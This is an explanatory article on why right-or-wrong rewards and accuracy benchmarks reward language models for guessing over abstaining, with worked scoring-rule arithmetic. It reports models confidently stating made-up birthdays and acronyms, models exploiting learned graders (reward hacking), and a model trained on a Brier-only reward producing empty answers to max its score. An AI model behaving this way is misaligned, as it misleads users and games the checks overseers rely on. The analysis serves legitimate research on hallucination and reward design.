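# Binary correctness rewards as improper scoring rules that make guessing pay

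## Right-or-wrong rewards, abstention and scoring rules

A binary correctness reward gives a language model 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". AI developers use it to train models on mathematics, programming and other problems with checkable answers, and many of the best-known tests of language models use the same scoring. Since 2025 researchers have argued that this scoring makes guessing worthwhile, and that this helps explain why models confidently state falsehoods. Their argument draws partly on the theory of scoring rules, which meteorologists and statisticians developed to judge forecasts.

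A language model has no good way of knowing the birthday of someone who is not famous. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to give the day and month only if it knew. On three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

The model could also have given a vague answer, "Sometime in autumn," or said "I don't know." Both would have been true, but a grader who wants the exact date gives them zero. OpenAI's blog post about the same research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), points out that a specific date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. On 1,000 such questions, a model that always names a date can expect about three points and some 997 false birthdays. A model that always says "I don't know" gives no false birthdays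 but gets no points, so a ranking by points puts it below the guesser.

Those false birthdays are hallucinations, plausible falsehoods that a language model states as if they were true. Some researchers use the word more broadly, for any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt, but the narrower sense is more useful here. A misspelt greeting, for example, is an error but not a hallucination. Hallucinations aren't limited to obscure facts. Kalai and his co-authors also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it returned 2 or 3.

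An abstention is a response that declines to give a specific answer, such as "I don't know" or a request for more context. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. A careful human assistant might have asked where the abbreviation came from, but all three chatbots gave wrong answers. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek's model answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Answering "Sometime in autumn" to a question about a date is harder to classify, because it gives some information but not the date. Most of the research sorts responses into correct answers, errors and abstentions and leaves out such hedges, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

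### How a model learns from a right-or-wrong check

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word across a large collection of text, then adjust it in further stages called post-training. One post-training method, outcome-based reinforcement learning, treats the model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. It shifts that distribution towards responses whose final result passes a check.

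*ReSyn* (2026), a paper on training models with automatically generated problems, describes the usual training cycle. The training software draws a question, and the model generates several candidate solutions. A verifier, often a simple program, returns 1 for each correct candidate and 0 for each incorrect one. The software then updates the model's parameters to make the successful candidates more probable and the unsuccessful ones less so. Over many questions, the model becomes more likely to produce whatever passes the verifier.

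How training turns rewards into updates affects what happens to "I don't know". *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone after pretraining. For each question, the software sampled 16 responses. It calculated each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines whether the update makes that response more or less likely, and how strongly.

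Suppose that 4 of the 16 responses are correct, and count only the reward for correctness. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the other twelve has about −0.58. If one of the twelve is "I don't know", the update pushes it down with the same weight as a confident falsehood, because the verifier returns only two values. If all 16 responses fail, every reward equals the average, so the rewards don't push the model in any direction.

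A right-or-wrong reward suits the problems that developers mostly train on. For mathematics, DeepSeek had the model put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the known solution. For programming, a compiler ran the model's code against prepared test cases. DeepSeek decided against using a second neural network to grade responses to reasoning tasks more finely. It did so because it had seen models exploit such graders during long training runs, getting high marks without doing the task well (reward hacking), and because retraining the graders takes computing power.

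In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the same work, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that they rewarded only the final prediction and left the reasoning before it unconstrained, because reasoning patterns set by humans might stop the model from finding better ones. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from solving 15.6% of problems on a 2024 American mathematics competition to solving 77.9%.

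*Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on an openly documented set of models, gave the method its common name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Its reward is a fixed positive amount for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *F-GRPO* (2026) notes that some developers use −1 in place of 0. Its formula gives −1 to every response that is not correct, including abstentions, so an abstention and an error still earn the same reward. DeepSeek's format reward, a bonus for placing the reasoning between the required markers, does not distinguish them either, because a wrong answer and an "I don't know" can both be correctly formatted. As recently as March 2026, *Reaching Beyond the Mode* called the binary correctness reward a standard choice.

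Developers also use rewards other than binary correctness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that verifiable rewards work only where someone can check the output objectively, and that even then they usually capture a narrow notion of quality. For open-ended requests, developers still rely on human preferences, often through a neural network that predicts them. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1, a model built for general use, with both kinds of reward. A finished chatbot's habits may therefore come from several rewards, which makes it hard to attribute any one habit to the binary reward just by looking at the chatbot.

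### The same rule in a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that developers and outsiders use to compare models. The main result is usually accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. Accuracy is the average score when each correct answer gets 1 and everything else gets 0, the same scores that the binary correctness reward gives. Kalai and his co-authors surveyed popular benchmarks and found that most grade this way.

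People often confuse training rewards with evaluation scores, but the two affect models differently. During training, the software computes the reward thousands of times and updates the model's parameters each time. An evaluation score can affect models only through people, who use it to decide which training data to use, which algorithm to keep or which version to release. OpenAI grants that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but claims that accuracy scores encourage developers to build models that guess.

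Training rewards and evaluation scores can treat errors and abstentions differently. A company could train a model with a reward that favours abstention over error, and the model could then place low on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. Another company could train on binary rewards and test the model with heavy deductions for wrong answers. Evidence about how models are rewarded in training is therefore not automatically evidence about how they are scored in evaluation, or vice versa.

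### Confidence, calibration and the forecaster

A guess does less harm when the reader knows it is a guess. A model can state its confidence as a probability beside its answer, for instance "30 September, 2% confident". Whether readers should trust such numbers depends on calibration, which is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are correct. Kalai and colleagues take the classic example, weather forecasting, from the statistician Philip Dawid. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other probability she gives.

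Expected calibration error is a common measure of the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Researchers group the model's answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model that states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 60 right has an error of 0.30. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0, but it can still hallucinate. Kalai and his co-authors observe that a model that is wrong every time and states 0% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated.

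In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wrote that forecasters may find it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather, and so may forecast something they do not believe. Meteorologists call this hedging. In ordinary speech a hedge is a cautious answer, but a forecaster who hedges in the technical sense may claim far more certainty than she has. Brier wanted a grading method that "cannot influence the forecaster in any undesirable way".

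A scoring rule is a formula that scores a reported probability against what turned out to be true. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definitions. Suppose a forecaster believes Q and reports P, and let S(P, Q) be her expected score, calculated from her own beliefs. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, so that no other report has a higher expected score than her actual belief. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q, so that every other report has a lower expected score.

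For example, an employer who pays a forecaster the same amount whatever she reports is using a proper rule, because she can't earn more by misreporting. The rule isn't strictly proper, because misreporting would have to lower her expected pay.

A scoring rule is improper if a forecaster can get a higher expected score by reporting something other than her true belief. Some improper rules look reasonable, such as the linear score, which is the probability she gave to what actually happened. Jolliffe and Stephenson show in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that she does best under this rule by pushing her forecasts to 0 or 100%.

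Brier's own formula is strictly proper. In its modern form, the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, so the forecaster wants the smallest expected score. If she gives rain a 70% chance and it rains, she scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09; if it stays dry, she scores 0.7² = 0.49. If she believes the 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming certainty would score a perfect 0 if it rains and the worst possible 1 if it stays dry, for an expected score of 0.30. Lowering the forecast to 60% also raises her expected score, to 0.22.

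A good Brier score requires telling wet days from dry ones as well as being calibrated. Brier published ten real forecasts for ten occasions, three of which had rain. They scored 0.19 on his original scale, which adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain and so runs from 0 to 2, twice the modern range. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated over those ten occasions but would have scored a worse 0.42.

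### The thesis

When a correct answer earns 1 and any other response earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Training language models on this reward, or choosing between them by a score of the same form, therefore favours models that give confident answers when they are unsure. A scoring rule that gives credit for honest uncertainty would remove the advantage of guessing.

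In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (July 2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues, all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, object that a binary training reward treats a lucky guess like a well-founded answer and an abstention like an error. They describe the problem in terms of proper scoring rules and propose using one to fix it, by having the model write a confidence beside its answer and subtracting a Brier score from its reward.

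Kalai and his co-authors, from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the case about evaluation in a preprint in September 2025 and in a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. They rely less on forecasting than on a comparison with students, who guess and bluff in exams because blank answers earn nothing. They would rather change the scoring of benchmarks that are already widely followed than add another specialised test for hallucination. Their theory is also the broader of the two, because it traces hallucination back to pretraining. They argue that pretraining produces false statements, even from error-free text, when facts such as birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. They use right-or-wrong grading to explain why later training has not eliminated these errors.

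## Why a guess outscores an admission of ignorance

Observation 1 in Kalai and colleagues' paper states formally that, under right-or-wrong grading, guessing is a better strategy than admitting ignorance. The proof, which they call trivial, takes only a few lines. The definitions need more attention because they determine which questions the result covers.

### Observation 1

Each question has a finite set of plausible responses, some of which are abstentions, and a grader gives each response a numerical score. Kalai and his co-authors call a grader binary if it scores every response 0 or 1, uses both scores, and gives every abstention 0. At least one actual answer must therefore score 1.

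A binary grader works like an answer key. The test-taker knows the question, the possible responses and which of them are abstentions, but does not know which key the examiner holds. The test-taker's beliefs are a probability distribution over the possible keys. Someone who knows nothing about a person's birthday gives a probability of 1/365 to each of 365 keys, one for each date. Someone who knows that the birthday is in autumn spreads the probability over about 90 of them.

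According to Observation 1, whatever the test-taker believes, no abstention is among the responses with the highest expected score.

In the proof, an abstention scores 0 under every key, so its expected score is 0. An answer scores 1 if the key marks it correct and 0 if not, so its expected score is its probability of being correct. Every key marks at least one answer correct, so these probabilities add up to at least 1 across all the answers. At least one answer therefore has a positive probability of being correct, and so a higher expected score than an abstention. If there are n possible answers, the best of them has an expected score of at least 1/n.

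A guess has a higher expected score than an abstention only if the model gives it some non-zero probability of being correct, a condition that *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) includes when it restates the result. A date that the test-taker has firmly ruled out has an expected score of 0, the same as a blank. Even then, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) notes that a guess never scores worse than an abstention. This is true on every question as well as on average, so even a test-taker who hates gambling has no reason to leave a blank. Kalai and colleagues therefore call guessing a dominant strategy, the game theory term for a choice that does at least as well as the alternatives in every outcome.

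This reasoning applies to a test-taker who wants points and knows how the examiner awards them. Whether a trained language model behaves the same way is an empirical question.

### What a penalty changes

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it gets four of them right and 36 wrong on average, for a score of 64. The chance of missing all 40 is about 1.5%, and even then it scores the same as if it had abstained.

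A scoring rule could instead deduct L points for each wrong answer, while still giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention. With L = 1, the abstaining model still scores 60, and the guessing model's score falls to 64 − 36 = 28.

The same arithmetic gives a rule for any single question. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L. Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better if and only if

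p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. Solving for L gives the penalty an examiner needs for a chosen threshold, L = t/(1 − t). At 75% confidence, a test-taker can expect three right answers for every wrong one, so a wrong answer has to lose three points to cancel the gain. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 need penalties of 1, 3 and 9. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints the middle penalty as 2, which would set the threshold at two-thirds, but the *Nature* version has 3.

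| Penalty L | Threshold t | Average score if the model guesses on the other 40 | Score if it abstains on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 64 | 60 |
| 1/9 | 0.10 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 28 | 60 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −44 | 60 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −260 | 60 |

A penalty for wrong answers can also reverse the ranking of real models. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, each written to have a single indisputable answer. GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong, and hardly ever abstained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and did not attempt the rest. GPT-4o is more accurate, but with L = 1 it scores −22.6 points per 100 questions against Claude's −7.2. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, higher than both.

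Wei and colleagues suggested this kind of penalty. They noted that with a penalty of 9, a model's total is positive only if it gets more than 90% of its attempted questions right, which none of their eight models did. But a positive total does not show that a model is choosing well which questions to answer, because the threshold applies to each question separately. Suppose a model is 95% sure of half its answers and 85% sure of the rest, and is right that often. With L = 9, it gains an average of half a point on each of the surer answers and loses an average of half a point on each of the others, so its expected total is zero. It would score higher if it declined to answer the less certain half.

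Counting abstentions separately does not by itself remove the reward for guessing. Wei and colleagues also reported an F-score, which combines the share of all questions a model gets right with the share of its attempts that are right. An extra attempt raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of success is more than half the model's current F-score, so a model with an F-score of 0.40 gains from a guess that is 21% likely to be right. This threshold is lower than the one Kalai gave when he pointed out to Wei and colleagues that the score rewards any guess with a better than even chance.

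The algebra does not determine what L should be. Kalai and colleagues observe that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up elevator capacity. They also observe that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank the outcomes, with a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any positive penalty is consistent with that ranking, so the guidelines are compatible with a threshold of 1% or of 99%. Binary grading is inconsistent with it, because wrong answers and no answer get the same score. They propose stating the penalty in the question itself, as an open rubric, and they and others have tested whether models adjust to it.

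### Paying for abstention instead

An examiner can get the same effect without negative marks by giving partial credit for abstentions. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores t and a wrong answer scores 0. If the probability of answering correctly is p, answering has an expected score of p and abstaining scores t, so answering is better when p > t.

Subtracting t from every score and then dividing by 1 − t turns this scheme into the penalty scheme. A correct answer is still worth 1, an abstention is worth 0, and a wrong answer is worth −t/(1 − t), which is −L. Subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number doesn't change which response has the highest expected score on any question.

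In the 100-question example, L = 1 corresponds to half a point for each abstention, so the abstaining model gets 60 + 20 = 80 and the guessing model gets 64. The abstaining model still scores higher, but by 16 points instead of the 32 under the penalty. Kalai and colleagues used the abstention credit in their main experiment because they think it is simpler to understand. If "I don't know" earns 75% of the marks, for example, one should answer only when more than 75% sure.

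### Chow's rule for classifiers

The threshold is much older than language models. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the formal analysis to C. K. Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers. Chow studied pattern recognition, in which a machine assigns an input, such as a scanned character, to one of several classes. He allowed the machine to reject a doubtful case instead of classifying it.

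Dalitz (2009) describes Chow's 1970 rule in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*. The classifier rejects a case if the most probable class has a probability below 1 − t. Here t is the highest acceptable chance of error, so it equals one minus the confidence threshold used above. The best value of t is the penalty for a rejection divided by the penalty for an error.

On a test, we can measure both losses from the score for a correct answer. Abstaining loses one point. A wrong answer loses that point plus a penalty of L, for a total of 1 + L. The highest acceptable chance of error is the ratio of these losses, 1/(1 + L), so the required confidence is 1 − 1/(1 + L), or L/(1 + L), as before. Under binary grading, abstaining loses as much as a wrong answer, so the ratio is 1 and guessing is acceptable unless the answer is certain to be wrong. The ratio is still 1 if everything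 that is not correct scores −1 instead of 0, as some developers have it.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) restate the rule in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* and note that answering and rejecting have the same expected loss exactly at the threshold. They also show that a threshold can be derived without assigning a loss to abstention. A designer might want the machine to answer as many cases as possible while keeping its error rate below a limit, or to make as few errors as possible while answering a fixed share of cases. Both aims lead to answering when the risk of error is below some threshold and rejecting when it is above.

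Chow assumed that the machine has the true probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that his rule only requires the machine to determine which side of the threshold a case falls on. If the threshold is 80%, a probability of 88% leads to the same decision as 96%. Putting cases on the wrong side still lowers the score. Suppose L = 3 and a model is 90% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time. By its own estimate, it gains an average of 0.6 points per answer, so it answers, but it actually loses an average of 0.6.

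Under binary grading, the same overconfidence would not lower the model's score, because the model only has to pick the most likely answer, without estimating its probability. A penalty for wrong answers also tests that estimate, so a model with a poor estimate can score badly even if it applies the rule to that estimate. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* lists a usable estimate of p as one of its conditions for obeying a stated threshold.

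### Questions with no right answer

Chow also assumed that every case belongs to a known class. Real scans contain broken characters and stray marks that belong to none, and Dalitz explains that researchers later added a separate kind of rejection for these.

Observation 1 assumes that a binary grader marks at least one answer correct. If a model is asked for the birthday of a person who never existed, and the grader gives 0 to every response, guessing and abstaining score the same. But the model can expect a tie only if it is certain that the question has no answer. If it thinks this is 99% likely, it can still gain from guessing because there is a 1% chance that an answer exists.

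Kalai and colleagues give unlisted birthdays and impossible questions as examples of unanswerable questions, and conclude that accuracy favours guessing when a model is uncertain. Their definitions support this for the birthday, which has a correct answer that the model cannot find. If a model recognises a question as impossible, making up an answer scores the same as declining to answer.

Some benchmarks do reward admitting ignorance. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, is which of two people seen running from a bombing, a Christian and a Muslim, probably planted the bomb. The listed correct answer is that one cannot know. A grader that gives this response a score of 1 is not binary in the sense of Observation 1, and abstaining can then be the best choice.

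### How much a guess is worth

Guessing dominates abstaining, but its advantage can be tiny. The expected gain from a guess is p, the probability that it is correct, which is about 0.003 points for a random birthday. On a test of 100 unknown birthdays, a model that guesses every time has a 76% chance of scoring zero, the same as a model that always abstains.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) compares four widely used benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. On MMLU, an exam-style test with four options per question, a model that knows nothing can expect 0.25 points from a random guess, about 90 times what it can expect from guessing a birthday at random. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems with numerical answers, a random number is almost sure to be wrong, and Ravikumar notes that the advantage of guessing depends on the model having some signal above noise. The incentive to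 guess is therefore strongest where a model has partial knowledge or the format offers few options.

The penalty for a wrong answer that would remove the incentive to guess varies in the same way. A random birthday guess scores worse on average than not answering once the penalty exceeds 1/364 of a point, while a random choice among four options scores better until the penalty reaches a third of a point.

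A small p also makes rewards rare in training. If all 16 responses in one of DeepSeek's training groups name a random date, the chance that at least one is right is about 4%, and if none is right, the rewards have no effect. A single correct guess in the group receives an advantage of about +3.9, more than twice what each correct response receives in a group with four. Observation 1 cannot show how much guessing this produces over a long training run.

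Search and other tools change p, but the proof holds regardless of how a model finds its answers. Kalai and colleagues stress that binary grading still rewards a guess whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer. But better tools make such failures less common. If search raised the number of known answers in the 100-question example from 60 to 90, and the model still had a 10% chance on each of the rest, guessing would add one point instead of four, and nine errors instead of 36.

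### Whether to answer, and in what tone

Observation 1 concerns the choice between answering and abstaining, not why a wrong answer should sound confident. Kalai and colleagues correctly describe an overconfident "best guess" as optimal under binary grading, but the same guess can score just as well with an admission of doubt attached.

SimpleQA's grading instructions show this in practice. The grader is a language model, and Wei and colleagues give it examples to follow, including a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. A response that names both daughters correctly but adds that the speaker is unsure counts as correct, while a wrong name counts as incorrect however tentative the response is.

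Vague answers do lose points. If the correct figure is 120,000, the instructions class "around 100k" as not attempted, and a response that offers several alternative pairs of names is incorrect even if one pair is right. A model therefore scores better by committing to one specific answer, but tone doesn't affect the score, so it could begin every guess with "I'm not sure, but" without losing points.

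## In what sense the reward is improper, and what a proper one pays

A scoring rule scores a reported probability, but a binary correctness reward does not require one, so whether the reward is improper depends on what we count as the model's report. The report could be the confidence the model writes beside its answer, the distribution of its answers when asked the same question many times, or its choice to answer instead of abstaining. The textbook definition of "improper" fits the distribution of answers exactly and the choice to answer only loosely, but it does not fit the written confidence.

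### Confidence that earns nothing

Suppose a model writes "3 July, 60% confident" and the training software checks only the date. If the date has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.6 whether the model states 60%, 5% or 100% confidence. Because an honest number does as well as any other but no better, the reward is a proper but not strictly proper scoring rule for stated confidence, like the employer's flat payment to the forecaster.

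In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a reward by two functions of the stated confidence c, f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. They want f to rise with c and g to fall, an honest c to have the highest expected reward, and the expected reward for an honest answer to rise with its probability of being right. The binary reward sets f = 1 and g = 0. It meets the third condition, but it meets the first two only in a weak form that allows ties, because neither f nor g depends on c.

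The binary reward therefore does not favour writing 95% over writing 50%. Damani and colleagues trained a model on this reward and asked for its confidence only when they tested it. Its stated confidence was very high on almost everything. Something besides the incentive must explain this overconfidence, perhaps a habit left over from pretraining or a side effect of the updates. By Tan and colleagues' definition, the binary reward has no bias in either direction, although they place it at the overconfident end of a spectrum because it is the limit of a family of rewards that penalise overconfidence less than underconfidence.

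### The policy as a forecast

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A with a 0.6 chance of being right and B with a 0.4 chance. The answer key already settles which one is right, but as Damani and colleagues note in a footnote, a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain about a settled fact. We can read the 0.6 as a frequency, meaning that A is right for 60% of the questions that look the same to the model.

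The policy gives A with some probability π(A) and B with probability π(B). Its expected reward is

π(A) × 0.6 + π(B) × 0.4,

or, with more answers, the sum over all answers of the probability that the policy gives the answer times the probability that the answer is correct. Put another way, the policy's average reward on a question is the probability it gave to the correct answer. That is the linear score.

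A policy that matched its beliefs would answer A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, for an expected score of 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. Answering A 80% of the time scores 0.56, and always answering A scores 0.60. The rule is improper because the distribution that matches the policy's beliefs has a lower expected score than one that doesn't. Gneiting and Raftery reject the linear score for this reason "despite its intuitive appeal". In their example, a forecaster whose beliefs follow a bell curve scores better by reporting a narrow uniform distribution around its centre.

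Training pushes in the same direction even when the policy starts out honest. At 60:40, answer A earns 0.6 on average and B earns 0.4, while the policy's overall average is 0.52. The updates therefore make A more likely on average. This push disappears only when the policy always gives the same answer or the answers are equally likely to be right.

A result that Gneiting and Raftery credit to John McCarthy and Leonard Savage, and state rigorously, shows the problem geometrically. For a forecast of two outcomes, an honest forecaster's expected score is a curve when plotted against her belief p, and the expected score of any fixed report is a straight line on the same graph. A rule is proper exactly when the curve is convex and each report's line touches the curve at that report's own value and never rises above it.

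Under the linear score the curve is p² + (1 − p)², which is convex. The line for a report of 0.6 meets the curve at p = 0.6, where both have a height of 0.52. But the line's slope there is 0.2 and the curve's is 0.4, so the line crosses the curve and lies above it just to the left. Someone who believes 0.55 therefore has an expected score of 0.51 if they report 0.6, but only 0.505 if they report 0.55.

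Tilting the line until it is tangent to the curve makes the rule proper. A report of 0.6 for A then scores 0.68 if A is right and 0.28 if B is right, instead of 0.6 and 0.4. In general, the new rule gives twice the probability of the correct answer minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. Apart from a constant, this is the Brier score with its sign reversed. A forecaster who honestly reports 0.6 still expects 0.52, but one with the same belief who claims certainty in A scores 1 or −1 and expects only 0.20.

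This repair requires a probability for every possible answer, which is practical when the options are listed in advance. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) train a model that returns one probability for each listed option, and they score those probabilities with the sum of the Brier score and a logarithmic score. Damani and colleagues consider it generally impractical to list and score every possible answer when a model reasons at length before writing a free-form answer.

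The impropriety matters because researchers often estimate a model's confidence by sampling several answers and counting how many agree. An honest policy would give A in about 60 of 100 samples, which is a fair indication of how far to trust that answer. A policy that maximises the binary reward gives A in all 100, so the agreement no longer reflects the 40% chance of error. Here the reward does encourage overconfidence, although it appears in the model's consistency across samples and not in anything the model writes.

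Training samples the policy's answers, whereas a benchmark may take only the most probable one. Accuracy is then what Gneiting and Raftery call the zero-one score, which is 1 if the outcome the forecaster rated most probable happens. This score is proper but not strictly proper. A policy that gives A a probability of 51% gets the same score as one that gives it 99%, so sharpening the distribution doesn't raise the score. Brehmer and Gneiting show that the linear score also becomes the zero-one score after a standard correction, which scores each forecast as if the forecaster had reported whatever would maximize her expected score, honest or not.

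### A penalty for drifting

Developers sometimes subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They usually measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(p/β), where p is the answer's chance of being right.

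In the example, this multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(0.2/β). If the starting model was honest and gave A 60% of the time, the best policy gives A about 65% of the time with β = 1, about 92% with β = 0.1, and almost always with β = 0.01. A strong penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, which helps if that point was honest, but it does not make the reward proper. A model that started at 50:50 would end up at an honest 60:40 if β were about 0.49, but with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1 it would need a β of about 0.36 to reach an honest 90:10.

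In theory, training with the penalty should preserve the starting model's variety among correct answers, because it multiplies the probability of each one by the same factor. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which this fails. The model writes strings of three symbols, choosing each symbol based only on the one before. A string passes the check if its first and last symbols match, which nine strings do. As the penalty weakened, nearly every string the model wrote passed, but at one setting 97% of the probability went to the three strings that repeat a single symbol. Ideally, the other six would have kept about half. Because the model can't use the first symbol when choosing the third, copying the previous symbol each time was the easiest way to pass.

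Following other recent work on training models to reason, Damani and colleagues left the penalty out of their main experiments, so nothing in their objective kept the policy from concentrating on one answer.

### The choice to answer

The definition of a proper scoring rule covers reported probabilities, so it does not apply directly to an abstention. It does apply if the model reports a confidence q and software gives the answer when q is above a threshold t and abstains otherwise. The reward is then a scoring rule for q, with 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. Reporting q honestly always leads to the decision with the higher expected reward, so the rule is proper. It isn't strictly proper, because any other number on the same side of t leads to the same decision.

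Binary grading sets the confidence threshold t to 0, so any positive confidence exceeds it and the model always answers. That threshold suits someone who loses nothing from a wrong answer, but not a reader who would rather get no answer than one with less than a 75% chance of being right. People who call the reward improper because it discourages "I don't know" describe a real problem, but they use the word loosely, because the reward gives no one a reason to misreport a belief.

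### Correctness minus the Brier score

Damani and colleagues propose fixing the correctness reward by subtracting a Brier score computed from the stated confidence q. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². At 60% confidence, a right answer earns 0.84 and a wrong one earns −0.36.

Their theorem has two parts. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's true chance of being right. Among answers with honest confidence, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Both follow from one line of algebra. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

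p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is a penalty for misstating the confidence, and it vanishes only when q = p, which proves the first part. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, and this proves the second part. No combination of answer and confidence does better than the answer most likely to be correct, stated with its true probability, because p² is largest for that answer and the penalty is never negative.

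If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence earns an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% earns 0.20 and stating 0% earns 0. The reward is strictly proper for the stated confidence, and it does not reduce accuracy, at least for a model that can find the best policy.

The change makes less difference to the other two kinds of report. A policy that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, with honest confidence in each, has an expected reward of 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.28. One that always gives A, also with honest confidence, gets 0.36. The policy still does best by always giving its most likely answer, though it now also states its 60% confidence. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* describes the theorem's guarantee in the same way.

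Guessing also still beats abstaining. If the grader marks "I don't know" as wrong, that answer earns at most 0, with a stated confidence of 0%. A random birthday with an honest confidence of 1/365 earns about 0.0000075 on average. In principle, the model would therefore keep giving false birthdays, each marked as almost certainly false, and the reader or other software would have to discard them.

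Tan and colleagues leave open how to grade unanswerable questions. If a grader counts "not enough information" as correct, the best response is to give that answer with 100% confidence. A grader could instead expect an attempt with a confidence near 0% and a note about what is missing.

### How large the calibration term can be

The Brier score cannot be replaced by just any proper scoring rule, and it also fails when used without the reward for correctness. A model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct then earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain to be wrong. The model can therefore get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it gave empty or trivial answers and its accuracy fell to zero.

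The reward for correctness has to be large enough to outweigh this temptation. To find out how large, Damani and colleagues consider rewards of the form λ × correctness − S, where λ is the payment for being right and S is any proper scoring rule in which lower is better. (Writers differ on the direction. Gneiting and Raftery treat high scores as good, while *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most of the newer literature has adopted the opposite convention.) Let S(p, 1) be the loss for stating confidence p and being right, and S(p, 0) the loss for stating p and being wrong. An honest answer then has the expected reward

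W(p) = λp − pS(p, 1) − (1 − p)S(p, 0).

Better answers should never earn less, so W must not fall as p rises. A small increase in p changes W in two ways. The answer is right slightly more often, and the stated confidence moves up with it. The second change has no effect at the margin, because under a smooth proper rule an honest report is already at its best value. What remains is the slope

W′(p) = λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)].

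The condition is therefore that S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) never exceeds λ. The last line of the published proof omits the λ, but the proof's statement of the condition is correct. At any stated confidence, being right instead of wrong must not increase the calibration loss by more than λ, the reward for being right. For the Brier score the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so λ = 1 is the smallest value that works. Doubling the weight of the Brier score without raising λ breaks the condition.

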